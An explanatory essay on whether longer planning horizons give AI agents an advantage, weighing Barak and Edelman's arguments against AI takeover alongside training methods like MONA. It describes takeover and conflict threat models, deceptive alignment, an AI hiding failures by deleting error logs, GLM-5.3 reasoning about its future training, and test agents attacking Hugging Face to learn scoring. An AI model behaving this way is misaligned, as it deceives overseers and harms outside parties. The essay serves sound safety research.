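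Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' similarity. Suppose two copies of one model have to collect different balls. Each predicts that the other will take the red ball, so both go for the blue one and collide. Both then correct in the same way and collide again. In tests where agents had to choose different targets, those using theory of mind predicted each other correctly only about 30% of the time. When they all had to choose the same target, they were right over 90% of the time, but there they could succeed without predicting anything.

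The comparison changed how the agents reasoned about each other but not their planning horizon, so a longer horizon does not explain the gain from 207 to 400. The result does suggest a limit on planning against similar rivals. If an agent has a 30% chance of predicting each move correctly, and its errors are independent, it has a 9% chance of predicting two moves in a row and less than a 3% chance of predicting three. Such an agent would gain little by planning many of its rivals' moves ahead.

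## What AI risk arguments need from the claim

Only some arguments that people could lose control of AI rely on the claim that longer planning horizons win. In a 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman examined one that does. They accept that a future AI system may far outperform today's humans in many fields and might carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that it could take control from people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

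### Two hypotheses about loss of control

Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if two hypotheses are both true. One is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals. The other is that in several key domains, "only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful", so a company or country that used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

The hypothesis about key domains matters because a hostile AI would be competing with people who have AI engineers, AI security experts and AI advisers. If AIs with short-term goals were just as powerful, the hostile AI would have no better tools than its opponents. Barak and Edelman compare this to a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other run entirely by AI.

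The AI-run firm would need strategies that people could not find or follow with the help of an AI adviser. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could understand the reason and check the result. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the firm follows it for years. A chess engine's queen sacrifice can also lack a short explanation, since its only full justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that company boards would trust them.

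Their line between short-term and long-term work is open to dispute. They count engineering and science as short-term because people can judge a bridge design or a research paper when it is finished, and they count leading a company as long-term. A commenter on the essay objected that Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, was not clearly useful until Perelman completed the proof. The commenter also noted that many companies mainly want to do well next quarter. If good research depends on distant aims, AIs with long-term goals could have an advantage in science as well as in management.

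### Forecasts that decay with distance

Barak and Edelman doubt the hypothesis about key domains mainly because intelligence helps less with predictions about the distant future. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the weather's normal variation. A forecaster whose first measurements are off by 1% of that variation can predict the weather about 13 days ahead, and one whose measurements are ten times as accurate can predict it about 20 days ahead. After 20 days, neither does better than the seasonal average.

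Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage over people to be largest at medium planning horizons, where forecasting is hard but still possible. This fits the earlier experiments on learned models, in which prediction errors made long plans unreliable.

But some things that matter in a long contest can keep growing, rather than fluctuating around an average as the weather does. Critics of the essay pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time and are still far from any physical limit. If two funds start out equal and one grows by 4% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about 2.6 times as large as the second after a century, without its managers having to predict any particular event.

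One answer to these critics is that a simple rule captures most of what is predictable over such long periods, and people can follow simple rules too. This is a good reply to the idea that an AI would win through intricate plans, but a weaker one to the idea that it would win through patience, because people often know that saving more would make them richer and still don't. Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can usefully calculate, but an agent that gives more weight to the future can still accumulate more.

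### The test scores of chief executives

Barak and Edelman also use data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests when they entered the army. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives' actual average scores are much lower.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average yearly earnings, in Swedish kronor |
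|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

These scores are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps an executive, because companies choose executives for many qualities at once. Suppose 16 unrelated qualities, including intelligence, matter equally, and companies hire only people in the top 0.1% for all of them combined. Those people would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost the same as the large-company executives in the table. Executives at larger companies also score higher, which suggests that intelligence has some value in the job.

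But the same example partly supports Barak and Edelman. A candidate who was ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would still not make the top 0.1% overall. If leadership worked this way, an AI would need to excel at much more than processing information.

In a LessWrong discussion, Edelman (username benedelman) agreed that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He wrote that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, which is a major reason for his uncertainty. He added that even if smarter executives would do better, short-term AI advisers might give human executives the same benefit.

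### Training over long tasks

The essay's other argument about long horizons concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for success. If the reward comes only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of earning it shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a model finishes about 37% of 100-step tasks but only about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps, so it would learn almost nothing from the longer tasks.

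Reinforcement learning's success outside games and other simple settings is no longer as limited as Barak and Edelman described it in 2022. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long interactions. The system also uses separate computers to generate attempts and to update the model, so if 99 attempts take ten minutes and one takes three hours, the updates can begin without waiting for the slowest attempt.

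Z.ai trained a later version of the model, GLM-5.3, with a similar method on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the training uses attempts one at a time instead of in batches, and splits long records of an agent's work into shorter, compacted segments.

These methods reduce the resources each attempt needs or make it easier to learn from, but they do not remove the exponential decline. Better models reach fewer dead ends per step, which slows the decline and makes tasks that were once hopeless useful for training. A model that can notice and undo its mistakes reaches even fewer.

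Plans that take years are harder to train on because nobody can run the next decade of a company's history thousands of times to see which strategy works best. Developers can repeat a coding task that many times because they can reset the computer after each attempt. Recent training methods show that AI companies are not limited to very short tasks, but they do not show that companies can train an AI directly on the results of ten-year plans. METR's time horizons measure task length, so their growth does not show this either.

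### Three separate arguments

Three arguments for losing control to AI are easy to confuse:

- The adoption argument is that users who refuse long-horizon AI will fall behind, so AIs with long-term goals will end up doing most of the important work.
- The conflict argument is that an AI that plans far ahead will defeat the people who try to stop it.
- The training argument is that training will give AIs long-term goals even if nobody gains a competitive advantage from them.

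The adoption and conflict arguments both depend on some version of the claim that longer planning horizons give agents a competitive advantage. The training argument could be right even if long-range planning were useless in competition.

### Would users fall behind without long-horizon AI?

The adoption argument is a special case of Hanson's prediction that competition will select for longer views. It depends on a weaker claim than Barak and Edelman suggest, because long-horizon AI does not have to dominate every alternative. One reader of their essay imagined that long-term goals improved an AI only as much as 50% more computing power would. Even then, almost everyone might choose the better AI.

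Suppose long-horizon AI lets a delivery firm grow 2% a year faster than an otherwise identical rival. After ten years, the firm would be about 22% larger. The rival would still be in business, but its owners would probably have noticed the gap and asked for the same software. A small advantage could therefore lead to widespread adoption, unless governments or social norms discouraged it. Customers and partners might also prefer a firm run by people if they trusted it more, which would offset some of the advantage.

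The adoption argument also needs a reason why users would want an AI with long-term goals of its own. A user with a ten-year goal could ask an AI every week for the best next steps and reward it for the quality of that week's advice. The plan would cover ten years, but the AI would care only about that week's reward. If this arrangement works nearly as well as using an AI that itself wants the ten-year result, competition does not force anyone to use the more dangerous kind.

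Edelman was less sure that the two kinds are different. In reply to a similar suggestion, he called an AI that is rewarded for the predicted long-term results of its plans an interesting middle ground, but closer to a long-term agent. He asked whether such an AI wouldn't plan to take power from people if its predictions were good enough to show that this would help. The answer depends on who makes the predictions. If people judge each plan and understand it, the AI gains nothing by proposing a takeover, but it might if it could hide that part of the plan or if another AI judged the plans.

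### Would a long-horizon AI win a conflict?

The conflict argument requires a larger advantage than the adoption argument, because the AI has to defeat people who have strong AI tools and know they are under attack. Barak and Edelman think prevention and deterrence could work against an AI, as they do against criminals and hostile states. For instance, short-term AI could help find and repair security flaws, which would also protect against human attackers.

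One of the critics' two main objections is that an AI might not need a better long-term plan. It could use simple short-term plans that rely on superior engineering, such as breaking into large numbers of computers. Edelman asked in reply why such an AI would be more likely to take over than a group of people with the same ambition and equally good AI tools. This reply is strong if the hostile AI has no large lead in ability, and Edelman limits it to that case. If the AI has such a lead, it could win through superior engineering without any advantage in planning.

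The other objection is that people would come to depend on AI for their defence. If the AIs guarding a power network were untrustworthy too, they might help the attacker. Edelman asked whether this assumes that the guards also have long-term goals that would lead them to cooperate with each other against people. A guard that wants only to pass today's inspection has little reason to join a conspiracy that would benefit it only next year. It might still ignore an attack if reporting it would lower its score today.

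A reader of the essay argued that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none works. They do not claim to have done so. Edelman wrote that their argument should lower some people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but that it does not rule catastrophe out.

The contests described earlier do not settle the conflict argument, because people who exploited the best-response program could rely on it to follow the same rule in every round. People trying to stop an AI could change their methods once they noticed a pattern, and an AI that planned far ahead would have to predict those changes too.

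### How training could produce long-term goals

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train many powerful AIs on short-term objectives. They argue that such training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if the goal helps with the objective or is closely correlated with it. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of human writing. If it instead tried to maximise its total score over a long text of its own, it could repeat "blah" forever, because the first few repetitions would score badly but the rest would be easy to predict. GPT-3, an early language model, did not do this, because its training did not reward it for making later words easier to predict.

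They also expect training to matter far more than what an AI learns on the job. They estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. At that rate, the worker would need 500,000 years to read as much (the essay mistakenly says 5 million). If most of an AI's habits come from training, short-term training should mostly produce short-term habits.

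One critic described two ways in which long-term goals could help with a short-term objective after all. The first begins with a company that trains an AI to write software:

1. The company runs the AI's code and rewards it for good results in the first hour, such as low computing costs and few complaints from users. This tells the company more than reading the code would.
2. The AI learns to write good code, but it also learns that it can hide problems, for example by deleting error logs.
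3. Weeks later, the company discovers the missing logs. It labels these cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them.
4. The AI may learn to leave the logs alone. Or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover weeks later, which means caring about what people find out long after the task is over.

If the company keeps correcting tampering that it discovers later and later, it may end up with an AI that cares about the distant future, even though the company only wanted good code today. This can happen even if the AI is no better than people at long-range planning. The process relies on competition, but companies gain their advantage from training on measured results, not from using agents that plan further ahead.

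Edelman objected that this requires companies to ignore a known danger. Even a superhuman AI would find it very hard to hide every sign of tampering, and a company with an untrustworthy AI would suffer much as it would with a dishonest accountant. That incentive protects the public less if the damage falls mostly on people outside the company, as with pollution, because the company then has less reason to fix the underlying problem. Training away the visible symptom can also be quicker than finding out why the AI tampered.

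The other mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Suppose an AI happens to acquire the goal of having as many copies of itself as possible in 20 years. If it understands that training will change its goals when it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well. So does an AI with almost any other long-term goal. Training rewards all of them for the same good behaviour, so the rewards don't directly distinguish them from an AI that only wants to do the task.

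Edelman called this speculative but plausible, and gave a reason to expect otherwise. An AI whose goal is just to do the task can learn how to do it well from millions of training examples. An AI with a distant goal has to work out in every task that doing well serves its goal, and then how to do well, which should make it slightly worse on average. If so, training would favour the AI with the short-term goal. The strength of this argument depends on how much the extra reasoning reduces performance, which may be very little for a capable model.

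Edelman also wrote that deceptive alignment would have to occur extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument, because people could otherwise use the AIs that had turned out well. But to do that, people have to know which AIs those are. Suppose that out of 100 AIs, 90 have short-term goals and tamper with their results, five have short-term goals and are honest, and five have long-term goals and behave well for now. If a company catches and rejects the 90 that tamper, the share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 50%, and the ten remaining AIs all look equally good.

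In 2022, the critic guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under roughly the training methods of the time, and a 25% chance that deceptive alignment would become a serious problem that simple fixes did not solve. These were rough personal estimates about AI systems that did not exist yet.

### GLM-5.3 reasons about its own training

There is some evidence from more recent models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe records of standard tests at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The model sometimes reasoned that developers might use its answers for training. For instance, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers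 had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and these tests did not mention training or future models.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. An AI needs this reasoning to protect its goals from training, because it has to see that its present behaviour will affect what it later becomes. It is also a clear case of a long planning horizon, since the consequences come after the task ends and affect a later version of the model.

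GLM-5.3's behaviour falls well short of deceptive alignment. The goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it apparently thought its developers wanted, and it reasoned in this way only occasionally. A model can also consider its effect on future training without having a stable long-term goal. But the records show that a current model can, without being asked, take the step in reasoning that deceptive alignment requires.

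The likely origin of this behaviour matters more to the training argument. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of reward-seeking and metagaming during reinforcement learning. Metagaming means reasoning about how a test or training task works and what it will reward, not just about the task itself. OpenAI saw elaborate metagaming in one of its models by the end of training aimed at improving its abilities, and researchers sometimes found it hard to say whether the model thought it was being tested.

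If this guess is right, the model began to consider the distant effects of its actions because it was trying to score well, not because far-sighted models had beaten short-sighted ones. That would support the central step of the training argument. But the guess is based on reading the finished model's reasoning. A better test would be to compare versions of the same model from different stages of training and see when the reasoning first appeared. Højmark and Newman call for studies of this kind.

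GLM-5.3 may not be an isolated case. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those versions as their own future selves.

### Harm without long-term goals

AI agents can also do serious harm while pursuing a goal that ends with the task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigation did not cover how their training had led to this behaviour.

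A short planning horizon may even make such harm more likely. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing what an action will cause and giving that knowledge weight when choosing. An agent may be able to explain how a break-in affects its victims and still ignore those effects after spending hours trying to get past an obstacle. An agent that gave more weight to what happens after its task ends might have stopped, if it cared about the victims.

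### What short-horizon training costs

Developers who want AIs without long-term goals can try to train them over short horizons. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this that keeps some of the benefits of planning ahead, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent therefore doesn't learn from the action's actual later effects.

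Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A reviewer scores the tests from 0 to 1, and the AI earns 1 more point if the program passes them. The AI can write sound tests, which its program will pass 60% of the time, or subtly flawed tests, which its program will always pass. The reviewer can't see the flaw and gives both sets a score of 1. Under ordinary training, the AI earns an average total of 1.6 with sound tests and 2 with flawed tests, so it learns to write flawed tests. Under MONA, the program's later success doesn't count towards the reward for the tests, so the AI earns 1 for writing either set and has no reason to prefer the flawed ones.

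Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models in two-step tasks, and on simpler agents that moved around a grid for longer periods and could tamper with a sensor. MONA prevented agents from learning multi-step reward hacks (plans that earn a high reward in ways the designers did not intend), even when the overseer could not detect them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these hacks in the same settings.

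MONA can make an agent worse at its job if the overseer fails to recognise a good plan. Suppose the agent can choose between a conventional software design, which the overseer scores at 0.8, and an unusual one, which the overseer scores at 0.4. The finished program works half the time with the conventional design and always with the unusual one. In ordinary training, the reward is the overseer's score plus 1 if the program works, which averages 1.3 for the conventional design and 1.4 for the unusual one, so the agent learns to use the unusual design. Under MONA, only the overseer's score counts, so the agent learns to use the conventional design and half of its programs fail.

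Training with MONA therefore loses the value of good plans that overseers cannot recognise in advance. In chess, that value could be large, because even experts often do not understand an engine's move until later in the game. In business and politics, it should be small if Barak and Edelman are right that such plans bring little benefit in an unpredictable world. Comparing MONA with ordinary training would test their view more directly than the scores of Swedish executives do, but the tasks would have to be realistic and much longer than two steps.

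Short-horizon training causes a different problem when the correct answer is not known for years. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* notes that a model may be of little use on such questions if it optimizes only for results that people can verify soon after it answers. The essay proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For example, the question might be whether a bridge will open by the end of the year. In January, the model predicts the probability it will give in February. In February, it predicts the probability it will give in March, and so on. The reward for each answer depends on the next answer, and the reward for the December answer depends on whether the bridge opens.

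If every forecast in the chain is unbiased, the January forecast is an unbiased estimate of the final outcome, even though the model's rewards never depended on anything more than a month ahead. But errors can add up along the chain. If the model's prediction is one percentage point too high at each of 12 steps, the January forecast will be 12 points too high. The method could recover some of the usefulness lost to a short horizon, but it would probably work less well with longer chains.

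### Restricting long-horizon agents

Barak and Edelman suggest that researchers put more effort into building AIs that are just as powerful but restricted to short horizons, and use them to monitor other AIs. They also hoped developers could extract short-term parts from an AI with long-term goals, though Edelman later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard.

In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues went further, proposing that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. They worried that safety tests would not work on such agents, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

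How hard such a ban would be to enforce depends on whether longer horizons give agents an advantage. If long-horizon agents bring their users large profits or military advantages, companies and governments will have strong reasons to break the ban, and those that obey it will lose a lot. If short-horizon AI does nearly as well, they will lose little by obeying, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter violations.

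If the training argument is right, a company could obey the ban, train its AI only on short tasks and still end up with an AI that has long-term goals. A rule about how developers design and train their systems would miss this case. Regulators would also need evidence of what training had produced, such as records of the model's reasoning at different stages. Højmark and Newman urge developers who find update-aware reasoning during training to disclose it publicly.
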